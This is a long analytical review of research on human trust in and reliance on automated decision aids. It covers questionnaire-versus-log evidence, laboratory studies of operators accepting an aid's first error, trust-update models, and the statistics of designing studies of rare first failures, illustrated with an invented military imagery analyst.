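Trust scores do not seem to predict reliance well enough to replace much of the work of measuring it from logs. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and use of it, and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low." In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. An evaluator who judged operators by questionnaire after an upgrade might therefore overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

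*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link between reported trust and reliance on automation. The study, from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested 17 active-duty Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, managing four tasks at once: tracking a target, monitoring systems, handling communications and managing resources. Automation was available for every task, and was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

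Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in Jian's scale. During the trials, the software logged three behaviors. *Delegation* meant switching on the automation unprompted. *Compliance* meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell too low. *Reliance* meant the total time the automation was on.

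The two questionnaires agreed to some extent, in that aviators with a greater general tendency to trust automation gave higher ratings after the trials (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted how long aviators used the automation (p above 0.48 for both), whether they delegated, or whether they followed prompts. The task mattered much more. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They also followed prompts more often when they reported a heavier workload. How much they used the automation did not differ significantly between 70 and 90 percent reliability.

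Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires alone are poor predictors of use. They may be right, but their sample of 17 people is too small to rule out a relationship. In a study this size, a simple correlation across people has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of 0.3 would be missed about four times in five. The study gives p-values but no correlation coefficients for the link between trust and use, so readers cannot tell whether the estimates were close to zero or just imprecise. Ranes and colleagues list the small sample, the narrow range of reliability and the artificial task among the study's limits.

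The study also measured how much aviators used the automation, not whether they relied on it too much. Using it more improved performance by about one point for every additional 10 percent of time engaged. The logs did not show whether an aviator accepted a particular wrong output, and five-minute trials are too short to show complacency that takes weeks to develop. The results therefore weaken the case for using a trust score instead of a log, but they do not show whether a change in Hale's trust would predict a change in her checking.

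An earlier study from the same laboratory used a task closer to hers. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army drone operators an aid that reported armored vehicles during a one-hour simulated mission. The operators had to verify each report. Half the operators received reports that were false 10 percent of the time, and the other half received reports that were false 30 percent of the time. Average scores on Jian's scale and a second trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups.

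Operators with the better aid did, however, agree more strongly that it analyzed problems consistently and that, when uncertain, they believed it rather than themselves. Wilson and colleagues planned for 34 operators but tested only 22, a sample that could easily miss a moderate difference in total scores. They recorded how operators used the aid but did not publish those results, so the study cannot show whether behavior followed the questionnaire or the aid's accuracy. The contrast with the strong effects that McGrath and colleagues found suggests that describing a system as good or bad may change trust scores much more than an hour of using one that is somewhat better or worse.

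Porter and Fealing had a much larger sample but a less realistic task. They asked 294 people recruited online to sort pictures of bullets and empty casings, either manually or with an automated helper that was 90 or 60 percent accurate. At first, TOAST scores fell among people with the less accurate helper and held steady among those with the more accurate one. In a later phase, participants chose between the helper and manual sorting for four pictures at a time, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for each error. More people tended to choose manual sorting as the penalty rose.

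Participants' final TOAST scores had almost no correlation with the study's measure of reliance (r = −0.03). With 294 people, even a moderate correlation would have been clear. But the study measured reliance by how steeply a person's choices changed with the penalty, not by how often they used the helper. Someone who always used it and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero, so the result is weaker evidence against TOAST than it appears. The stakes were also low, as participants earned at most two dollars.

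Trust predicts behavior in some settings. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) asked people whether they approved of an expert's position, had them talk with a conversational AI, and then asked again. People who rated the AI as more competent relied on it somewhat more, with a standardized coefficient of 0.21. Their opinion before the conversation mattered more than twice as much, at 0.48. This is consistent with a weak relationship that small studies will often miss, and it does not support estimating an individual operator's reliance from her trust score.

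### Connecting both to the same outcome

The best argument for questionnaires is that attitudes may change before behaviour does. Suppose Hale's commander requires her to open the map for every cue during her first 60 days. Her source-opening rate stays at 100 percent while her trust rises from 4 to 6.5. On day 61 the commander drops the rule, and she stops opening the map. The commander could not have predicted this from the log, but might have from a short questionnaire.

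This argument can hold even though the correlation across people is low. For example, one operator could usually rate the aid 6 and check 80 percent of cues, while another rates it 4 and checks 40 percent. Comparing the two would suggest that greater trust goes with more checking, yet each of them might check less whenever her own rating rises. Following one operator over time would show the relationship within a person, whereas the review by Patton and Wickens mostly addresses the relationship across people. Their finding that trust ratings respond faster than use to changes in reliability is consistent with ratings giving an early warning, but does not establish that they do.

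A log records what every operator does, all day, without interrupting her. Razin and Alexander point out that surveys capture only what a person is aware of, and Hale may honestly believe that she still checks as carefully as ever. But the log does not show why she agreed with the aid. She might accept a cue in ten seconds because she recognized the vehicle from the day before, because thirty more cues were waiting, or because she thought the aid was never wrong. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Razin and Alexander note that an overloaded operator may rely on a system out of necessity rather than trust, and the aviators' greater readiness to follow prompts under heavy workload is consistent with this. Recording the length of the queue in the log can help identify such cases, and evaluators can also ask the operator about a few recent decisions.

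Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioral measures. The combination is most useful when evaluators test both against one outcome that matters to the mission. For Hale's unit, that could be the number of wrong cues that operators accept and pass to the officers who order strikes, counted in simulator probes and rechecked live work. In one period, evaluators would record each operator's trust score, how often they opened sources and how long they took to accept cues. They would then check which of these measures predicted how many wrong cues the operator accepted in the next period.

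*Adjust for Trust* (2025) applies a similar design to single decisions. Participants rate their trust at the end of one problem, and the researchers compare that rating with whether participants accept the AI's answer on the next problem after initially disagreeing with it. The rating comes before the decision because a later rating may simply reflect how the decision turned out. A military version would need more time between measurements and enough wrong cues to make the outcome measurable.

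Such a test could show that either kind of measure is unnecessary. If trust scores predicted no errors that the log missed, the unit could stop collecting the scores. If operators accepted cues faster but caught just as many wrong ones, their speed would be a sign of skill, and evaluators should stop treating it as a warning.

Disagreement between the questionnaires and the logs would also be informative. An operator who reports little trust but accepts cues without opening the map is probably short of time and needs fewer cues or another person to help check them. One who reports complete trust but always opens the map may do so only because a rule requires it, and her commander should think carefully before relaxing that rule.

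## Laboratory experiments on an aid's first failure

In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answers, which Sergeant Hale's unit often lacks, and they can decide when the aid will fail. They have used this control to study what people do when a previously reliable aid makes an error. Their results are the basis for the common claim that operators handle an aid's first failure worse than later ones.

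The claim has two parts that need different evidence: people with an aid accept errors they would have avoided working alone, and they do so more often the first time the aid fails than the second. The first part has good support. The most direct test of the second is a single experiment in which only eleven people accepted the aid's error.

### First failures and second failures

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran that test with 88 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could open gauges and graphs to confirm the diagnosis before approving it. The experimenters had told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and had told them to check it.

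The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For half of them, this was its first error; the others had already seen one at the start. Nine of the 44 students facing a first error (20 percent) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 facing a second (4.5 percent). The students were randomly assigned to groups and the schedules were otherwise alike, so the earlier error probably caused the difference.

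The evidence is thin, however. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03 from a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.049, and would have given 0.09 if one fewer student had accepted the first failure. The experiment also varied how many correct diagnoses came just before the final error, and splitting the results by that number complicates the finding.

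| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the difference between first and second failures comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. After twenty, the groups were almost equal. Students who had seen twenty were also slightly less likely to accept a first failure than those who had seen five. Groups of 22 are too small to settle these points, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the length of the run. But the experiment does not support the idea that acceptance grows as correct cues accumulate, as Hale's did.

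### Whether the failure was hard to see

People might accept an aid's first error because the error is hard to spot. Manzey and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment with 56 students. Of these, 42 used one of three versions of an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, while the other 14 diagnosed the same faults without an aid. Thirteen of those 14 correctly identified the fault that the aid got wrong, but 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43 percent) accepted its wrong diagnosis. The fault was therefore easy enough to find, and having the aid made students less likely to find it.

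Many other designs lack a comparison with unaided operators. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Sibley, Devlin and colleagues had 73 people monitor three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34 percent of participants caught the miss, while 67 percent caught the false alarm. A miss gives the operator no reason to look, unlike a false alarm, which directs attention to the place where something is wrong. But because everyone had the automation, the study does not show how many people would have overlooked the same target unaided.

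Visibility is a particular problem in experiments on military target detection, because the targets are often meant to be hard to see. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, asked 16 military personnel to find targets camouflaged in terrain, using cues of varying reliability. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one, and examined how a cue's value depended on the accuracy of its position. In related work, experimenters sometimes hid a nuclear device in the scene and told participants that reporting it was their top priority. Cues helped people find ordinary targets but drew attention away from the device. This resembles a miss by Hale's aid more than the tanker error, because no cue pointed to the danger. The work shows that cues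 can narrow a search, but it does not compare a first failure with a second.

### Complacency or surprise

If the error was visible, the operator may have stopped checking out of complacency, or may have noticed the contradiction but been too surprised to interpret it. The mouse-click logs in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues help distinguish the two. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the necessary readings and eleven had opened them all.

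In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. Students then answered a questionnaire about what they had just seen. Six of the eleven who accepted the error had not checked everything. Four had opened all the right readings but could not report them correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. One student reported the contradictory readings correctly but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid.

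Surprise could explain the behavior of that one student at most. The rest had either not looked or not taken in what they saw. Manzey and colleagues compare the latter to "inattentional blindness," in which people miss something in plain view. In the first experiment, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace.

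This weakens the case for using source-opening rates to monitor operators. Eleven of the 18 students would have looked careful in a log of source openings. Time spent per reading would not have identified them in advance either, because while the aid was right they took as long as the students who later caught the error. Evaluators could have learned who was paying attention only by giving the students a wrong diagnosis, which supports using simulator probes that contain known errors.

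The logs also show that some of the reduction in checking was harmless. Over three blocks, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but unnecessary, yet still opened about 93 percent of the necessary ones. They skipped more when checking took more effort, completing 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex. An evaluator watching Hale would want to know whether the radio log she stopped opening was necessary or merely useful.

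### Decline within a session

Older experiments show that people get worse at detecting automation failures over time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures than those with alternating reliability.

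This experiment is the classic demonstration of complacency, but it does not isolate a first failure because the automation failed repeatedly. The constant-reliability condition included people whose automation was poor throughout, so the result suggests that consistent performance reduces checking even when it is poor. The effect also depended on competing work. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Hale's workload on day 71 could therefore matter as much as her 1,400 correct cues.

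*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports a later experiment in which the automation failed only once. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. This held for a simple monitoring task and for a complex task performed alongside others, but not for a complex task performed alone, where detection was equally good in both periods. Surprise does not easily explain the decline, because a single failure is as unfamiliar at minute five as at minute 25. But attention also fades during dull watchkeeping without automation, and that kind of fatigue would produce a decline on the simple task.

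Fatigue within a shift and complacency over a deployment would call for different remedies. A night's rest would restore an operator who was tired after 25 minutes, but it wouldn't help one who had concluded that the aid was never wrong. Monitoring also doesn't always decline within a session. The sampling-model study discussed earlier found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it better as time went on.

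### Training with planted failures

If experiencing one failure makes the next easier to catch, trainers could expose operators to a failure before they start work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with the same type of simulator. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, participants who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not. Even so, 21 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

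How a failure changes people's checking depends on the kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people. Some experienced the aid failing to raise an alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses became better at noticing problems that the aid had not flagged, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully and accepted wrong ones as often as before. Three-quarters of all participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. If the misses had made people more vigilant in general, both kinds of checking would have improved. It seems more likely that people learned to check the particular function that had failed. If so, training Hale with examples of launchers that the aid had missed would not have prepared her for a water tanker marked as a launcher.

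It is uncertain how long the effects of such training last. In the 2012 experiment, students who had seen an early failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings over the next two hours, compared with 92 percent for those who had not, and the gap did not close. But the two groups accepted the final error about equally often, with three students accepting it in one group and two in the other. The extra checking may not have produced a lasting gain in caught errors.

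The share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis also varies greatly between experiments, even in this one simulator. It was 21 and 75 percent in the two training studies, 43 percent in the first 2012 experiment, and 20 percent for first failures in the second. The finding that many people accept a visible error replicates well, but an evaluator could not use any of these percentages to forecast the share in a military unit.

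### How trust moves after each success and error

Some researchers ask for a trust rating after every decision, which shows how an operator's attitude might develop before and after a first failure. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people answered 40 memory questions. For each question, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an aid that was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1 to 2 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 4 to 5.

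The drop depended partly on the consequences of the aid's mistake. When the aid gave a wrong answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if participants abandoned their own right answer for it, and by 3.7 if they kept their own. Trust also tended to fall further when participants had first answered correctly on their own, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it suggests that people judge an aid more harshly for errors on questions they find easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) examines the role of difficulty with newer AI systems.

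Yang and colleagues describe a model in which trust at any moment follows a beta distribution, a curve that represents uncertainty about a proportion. A simple version works like a tally. If *a* is the accumulated weight of successes and *b* the accumulated weight of failures, then

expected trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds a larger number, *w*, to *b*. Suppose *w* is 6 and an operator starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, so her trust, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is 0.80. After 20 successes, her trust is 28/30, or 0.93. A failure then reduces it to 28/36, or 0.78, slightly below its starting level. If the failure comes first, her trust falls to 0.50 and takes about 20 successes to reach 0.78. These values are invented, but they roughly reproduce the results of Manzey and colleagues, whose students' trust fell below its starting level after a late failure and took about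 20 correct diagnoses to recover from an early one.

The tally would put Hale's trust at 0.999 after 1,400 successes, and a failure she noticed would lower it only to 0.994. An older model by Lee and Moray, which Yang and colleagues also describe, calculates trust from its previous level, the system's latest output and whether a fault has just occurred. In that model, a fault can cause a sharp drop in trust however long the preceding run of successes. Both models can fit an experiment with 20 or 50 trials, but they give different predictions for an operator who has seen more than a thousand correct cues, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test those predictions.

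Both models also assume that the operator finds out about the error. Yang's participants received the right answer after every question, and a wrong repair in the life-support simulator left the warning light on. Hale had no such feedback. In the experiment by Sibley and colleagues, trust fell among people who caught the automation's errors and rose among those who did not. An overlooked failure therefore affects trust as another success would, and it does not prepare the operator for a second failure.

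*Adjust for Trust* proposes that people with high trust in an AI system accept more of its wrong advice, while people with low trust reject more of its correct advice. If that is right, an aid's first failure comes when the operator is most inclined to accept wrong advice, and noticing the failure would make her reject correct advice for some time afterward.

Average trust and reliance curves can hide large differences between people, and may not describe any individual operator. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked 130 people to look for threats in drone images with the help of a detector that was 62 to 70 percent reliable. Some participants adjusted their trust steadily in line with the evidence, some gave ratings that swung widely, and some distrusted the detector throughout. The last group was the least likely to follow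 the detector without looking at the images.

### From hours to months

The main weakness of all these experiments as a guide to Hale's deployment is their length.

| | People using the aid | Time with the aid | Errors by the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 2 hours | 1 in 19 diagnoses |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 1 or 2 in 6 to 22 diagnoses |
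| Sibley and colleagues | 73 | 40 minutes | 2 in the session |
| Yang and colleagues | 75 | About 10 minutes | 4 to 12 in 40 answers |
| Chung and Yang | 130 | About 17 minutes | 30 to 38 in 100 alerts |
| Hale (invented) | 1 | 71 days | 1 in about 1,400 cues |

Experimenters make aids err often because rare errors take a long time to study. The life-support simulator produced about nine faults an hour, so a student would have needed some 155 hours, or four working weeks, to see 1,400 correct diagnoses before the first wrong one. Even displays that researchers treat as reliable fail far more often than Hale's aid. The best display in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) was 95 percent reliable, or wrong one time in 20, compared with about one time in a thousand for Hale's aid.

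Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects of experience usually develop over months and years, and that they cannot easily tell how compressing that experience into hours changed the results. The laboratory figures could be too low, because months of correct cues might produce habits that a two-hour session cannot. They could also be too high. The students had learned the system only days earlier and earned €70 whatever they did, while an operator whose cues can lead to a strike has far stronger reasons to look closely and may have colleagues who check her work.

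The experiments show that a trained person who has been warned and is opening the right sources can still miss a visible error, even within the first half hour of use. Hale could therefore have accepted the tanker cue in her first week. To find out whether the risk was higher on day 71, evaluators need to study operators with months of experience. Studies of drivers who use partial automation for weeks come closer to that than any of these sessions. Evaluators also need many operators, because each person has only one first failure, and only nine of the 44 students who faced one accepted the error.

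## The statistics of an event that happens once per operator

A study of first failures gets one yes-or-no result from each operator. Sergeant Hale either catches the water tanker error on day 71 or misses it. Evaluators can estimate the *miss rate*, the share of operators who fail to catch their first failure, only by counting across many people. Reaction time is much easier to study because an experimenter can test one person a hundred times in an afternoon and average the results.

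Giving Hale a second wrong cue would not solve the problem. Once she has learned about the tanker, she will probably open the map more often, so the second test would measure her changed behavior. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) estimated the size of this change from 26 studies in which pilots met rare events, such as traffic on the runway. Pilots missed 48 percent of the first such events and 29 percent of later ones. The gap was wider for events outside the window (50 and 23 percent) and absent for events on the instrument panel, perhaps because pilots already expect instrument trouble from real flying.

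The studies differed in other ways too, so experience may not explain the whole gap. Still, averaging an operator's first result with her later ones could badly understate the risk at a first failure. Sixty operators tested ten times each provide only 60 observations of a first failure. The other 540 tests have other uses, such as tracking changes in checking from week to week.

### How many first failures a study needs

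If *n* operators meet a first failure and a share *p* of them miss it, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose 40 operators meet a first failure and 20 miss it. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. Halving that margin takes four times as many operators. In the laboratory result described earlier, nine of 44 students accepted an aid's first error. Using a method suited to small samples, that result is compatible with a true rate of 11 to 35 percent.

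The formula fails if nobody misses, because it then gives a margin of zero. Evaluators can instead calculate how high the miss rate could be before a perfect record became too unlikely. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* operators catch the error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for *p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a new procedure. The same rule limits what Hale can conclude from a run of correct cues. A perfect record among 30 operators still allows a miss rate near 10 percent, which would mean about 50 missed first failures in a force of 500.

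Comparing two groups takes more people, since both rates are uncertain. An evaluator might want to know whether operators miss more first failures in month three than in week one. For a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p̄ is their average. Telling 50 percent from 30 percent takes 93 first failures per group, or 186 in all. The table below comes from MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, published by a British brain research unit, which uses a slightly different method and gives 95 for the same comparison.

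| Miss rates to tell apart | First failures needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 40 |
| 50% and 30% | 95 |
| 50% and 40% | 389 |
| 20% and 10% | 201 |

The experiment comparing students' first and second failures had 44 in each group. If the true rates were those it observed, 20 and 4.5 percent, a study of that size would detect the difference only about 60 percent of the time. A repeat of the same size that found no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence against the original result.

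### How long the failures take to arrive

These numbers refer to operators who meet a failure, and many will finish a deployment without meeting one. Let λ be the number of consequential failures per hour of use. In a short interval of *h* hours, an operator's chance of avoiding a failure is 1 − λh. Over *t* hours she passes through t/h such intervals, so her chance of avoiding a failure in all of them is (1 − λh)^(t/h), which approaches e^(−λt) as the intervals shrink. The share of operators who have met a failure by time *t* is therefore

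F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Engineers use the same formula for the lifetimes of components, as NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's online handbook, explains.

Suppose Hale and 59 colleagues use the aid for six hours a day over 90 days, or 540 hours each. The aid gives each of them a wrong cue about once every 50 days, or 300 hours of use. If three in five of these errors are serious enough to count as failures, each operator encounters a failure once per 500 hours on average. The table compares this aid with one that fails a tenth as often.

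| | One failure per 500 hours | One failure per 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who meet a failure in 540 hours | 66% | 10% |
| First failures among 60 operators | About 40 | About 6 |
| Margin of error around a 50% miss rate | 15 points | 40 points |
| Operators needed for 186 first failures | About 280 | About 1,800 |

Improving an aid therefore makes its failures much harder to study. Waiting longer is a poor remedy, because for 40 of 60 operators to experience a first failure with the better aid, each of the 60 would have to use it for 5,400 hours, or 900 days. By then, most of them would have left and the developer would have changed the software.

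Even the 40 first failures from the less reliable aid are too few to show a change over time. About 18 would occur in the first month, 13 in the second and nine in the third, because fewer operators each month would still not have experienced one. If the miss rate rose from 30 percent in month one to 50 percent in month three, comparing the 18 failures with the nine would detect the rise less than one time in five.

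The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but an aid may err more often in its first weeks in unfamiliar terrain or when the enemy changes its camouflage. NIST suggests approximating a changing rate with a separate constant rate for each week or month. Evaluators can then add up the expected failures from each period. Suppose the aid fails once per 250 hours in the first 30 days and once per 1,000 hours afterward. The expected number of failures per operator over the deployment is still 1.08, so about 40 of the 60 operators meet at least one. But 31 of them meet their first in the first month, and only nine do in the following two months. An evaluator who planned the study from the aid's average failure rate would see too few late failures, which matter most for complacency.

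### Crews that share an experience

The calculations so far have treated operators as independent. But members of a crew share a commander, a training course and a set of habits, so how one of them handled a failure helps predict how the others will. The *intracluster correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity as the variation between crews divided by the total variation. It ranges from 0, when crewmates are no more alike than operators from different crews, to 1, when all members of a crew respond identically.

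Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give the correction. With *m* people in each group, the study's total sample is worth only

effective sample = total sample / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

One example is a planned trial of medical advice with four doctors and 32 patients each. The total of 128 patients looked large enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. But a correlation of 0.017 between the outcomes of patients with the same doctor made them equivalent to only 84 independent patients, which lowered the chance to 61 percent. Adding doctors would have helped far more than adding patients. Sixteen doctors with ten patients each would have been enough to reach 80 percent, whereas four doctors would have needed almost 80 patients each.

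Hale and her 59 colleagues work in 12 crews of five. If the correlation within crews is 0.1, the divisor is 1.4 and 60 operators count as about 43. Their 40 first failures count as about 31, and the margin of error grows from 15 points to more than 17. The 0.1 is an assumption. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) is the nearest broad survey. It reanalysed 31 medical studies and found a median correlation of 0.010 across 1,039 variables, with a range from 0 to 0.840. Members of a crew who train and work together could easily be more alike than patients who share a doctor. At a correlation of 0.3, the 60 operators would count as only 27. A pilot study could estimate the correlation, though not precisely with so few crews.

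The correction does not account for conversation between crewmates. If Hale discovers the tanker error, she will probably mention it at dinner, and the other four will hear about a failure before they experience one. Hearing about an error may change people less than experiencing it, but evaluators cannot assume it has no effect. If crews talk, only the first person in each crew to experience a failure will do so without having heard about one. That leaves at most 12 observations, with a margin of 28 points.

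Those 12 first failures would also come early. A crew of five using an aid that fails once per 500 hours will, on average, meet its first failure after each person has worked 100 hours, or about day 17. By day 60, 97 percent of crews will have had one. If the tanker on day 71 were the first failure for Hale's crew, that crew would be a rare exception, and a study that relied on such crews to learn about month three would find almost none. With the better aid, about seven of the 12 crews would finish the deployment without a failure, so some first failures could come late, but very few.

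Operators can warn each other only about errors that someone has noticed. So evaluators should record which errors each crew discovered and when, and ask operators what they had heard about errors before their own first failure.

### Why naturally occurring failures mislead

More crews and longer studies reduce random error, but they do not correct the biases that come from waiting for an aid to fail on its own. An aid is most likely to err on difficult images, which are often difficult for people too. Suppose a unit patrols open desert in its first month and towns at dusk in its third. The aid's later errors will be harder to see, so the miss rate could rise even if operators check as carefully as before. Analysts can give the same cases to operators working without the aid, which would show how often people get them wrong when no cue misleads them.

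Unnoticed failures make the recorded miss rate too low. Suppose 40 operators each meet a first failure and half of them miss it. The 20 who catch it report it, but later investigations uncover only five of the 20 misses. The unit's records then show five misses among 25 known failures, a miss rate of 20 percent instead of 50.

Operators can also be slow to notice that an aid has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people used aids whose reliability silently fell by 0, 5 or 10 percent. People were more likely to report a failure after a larger loss or a longer period of use. But in the later parts of the session, the loss needed for half of them to report a failure was larger for aids that started at 90 percent reliability than for aids that started at 75 percent. Both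 aids were far less reliable than Hale's, but if the pattern extends to hers, operator reports will be least complete for the most reliable aids.

An operator who never learns that she accepted a wrong cue will find the next one just as surprising, so both could be considered first failures. But counting every error up to the first one caught gives extra weight to operators who miss more errors. Suppose one operator catches her first wrong cue and another misses three before catching a fourth. This method gives three misses out of five, although only half of the operators missed their first wrong cue. Evaluators can avoid this problem by counting only each operator's first wrong cue, whether or not she noticed it was wrong.

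Some operators leave, or reach the end of the study, without meeting a failure. Statisticians call this *censoring*. Leaving these operators out distorts even the estimate of the aid's failure rate. Among the 60 operators whose aid fails once per 500 hours, the 40 who meet a failure do so after 222 hours on average. An evaluator who used only those 40 would conclude that the aid fails more than twice as often as it does. The correct estimate divides the number of first failures by all the hours that operators worked before meeting one, including the hours of the 20 who never did.

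This correction works if departures are unrelated to how operators handle the aid. Suppose 30 careful operators have a miss rate of 20 percent and 30 hurried ones have a miss rate of 60 percent, for an average of 40 percent. If the unit promotes 20 of the careful operators out of the job by day 60, the average among those who remain rises to 50 percent, although no operator's miss rate has changed. Workload can have a similar effect. Busy operators tend to meet their first failure early, so late first failures come disproportionately from quiet posts, where operators have more time to check.

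### Randomly assigning the week of a staged failure

Evaluators could remove most of these biases by staging the failure and choosing its date at random. Suppose they prepare one wrong cue, similar to the tanker, and a computer randomly assigns half the crews to receive it on day 10 and the other half on day 80. The crews don't know the date. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in skill, workload and temperament. The cue is equally difficult on both days, and evaluators know about every miss. If 30 percent of operators miss it on day 10 and 50 percent miss it on day 80, the longer time in the unit probably caused the increase.

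All five members of a crew should receive the cue during the same shift, before they can warn one another. Their answers would still be correlated, and if that correlation is 0.1, each group needs 130 operators instead of 93, or 27 crews. The full study would take 54 crews and 270 operators. Adding more dates would show the shape of the change but would leave fewer operators on each date, and two dates far apart give the best chance of detecting a steady rise. If evaluators may not place the cue in live work, they could deliver it in a simulator session.

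The 88-student experiment used a small version of this design. In *Misuse of automation*, an early report of that experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe hiding the timing by telling everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, although some sessions ended after one block and the rest after four. Students missed slightly fewer first failures after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but allowing for chance, the longer run of correct diagnoses could have lowered the miss rate by as much as 37 percentage points or raised it by as much as ten. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* found the opposite tendency, as more people caught a failure early in a half-hour session than late. Neither result rules out a large effect over weeks.

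Natural failures limit this design in the field. If an aid fails once per 500 hours, about 62 percent of its operators would have met a failure by day 80, so the staged cue would not be their first. Analyzing only the other 38 percent would bring back the selection bias that random assignment was supposed to remove. Comparing all operators as assigned would still be fair, but it would measure the effect of ordinary use, including anything operators learned from earlier failures. If the aid fails once per 5,000 hours, only 9 percent would have met a failure by day 80. Staging therefore works best for very reliable aids, whose natural failures are too rare to study.

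Departures also remain a problem, because an operator who leaves on day 50 cannot take a test on day 80. Evaluators can calculate how much departures could change the measured miss rate. If 20 of 130 operators leave and 55 of the other 110 miss the cue, the miss rate is 50 percent among those tested. The rate for all 130 would have been 42 percent if everyone who left had caught the cue, and 58 percent if they had all missed it.

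A rise between day 10 and day 80 could also come from something other than experience with the aid, such as fatigue late in a deployment. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose a design that separates these explanations by randomly staggering when people start and stop using an algorithm. They define the *habituation effect* as the difference, at one moment, between people who have had the algorithm all along and people who are getting it for the first time.

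For Hale's unit, evaluators could present the same scene to three groups on day 80. One group has used the aid since day 1, another receives it that day, and the last works without it. Suppose 50 percent of the long-term users mistake the tanker for a launcher, compared with 30 percent of the new users and 10 percent of those without the aid. Having the aid then adds 20 percentage points to the error rate, and habituation adds another 20. All three groups are equally far into the deployment, so fatigue cannot explain the differences.

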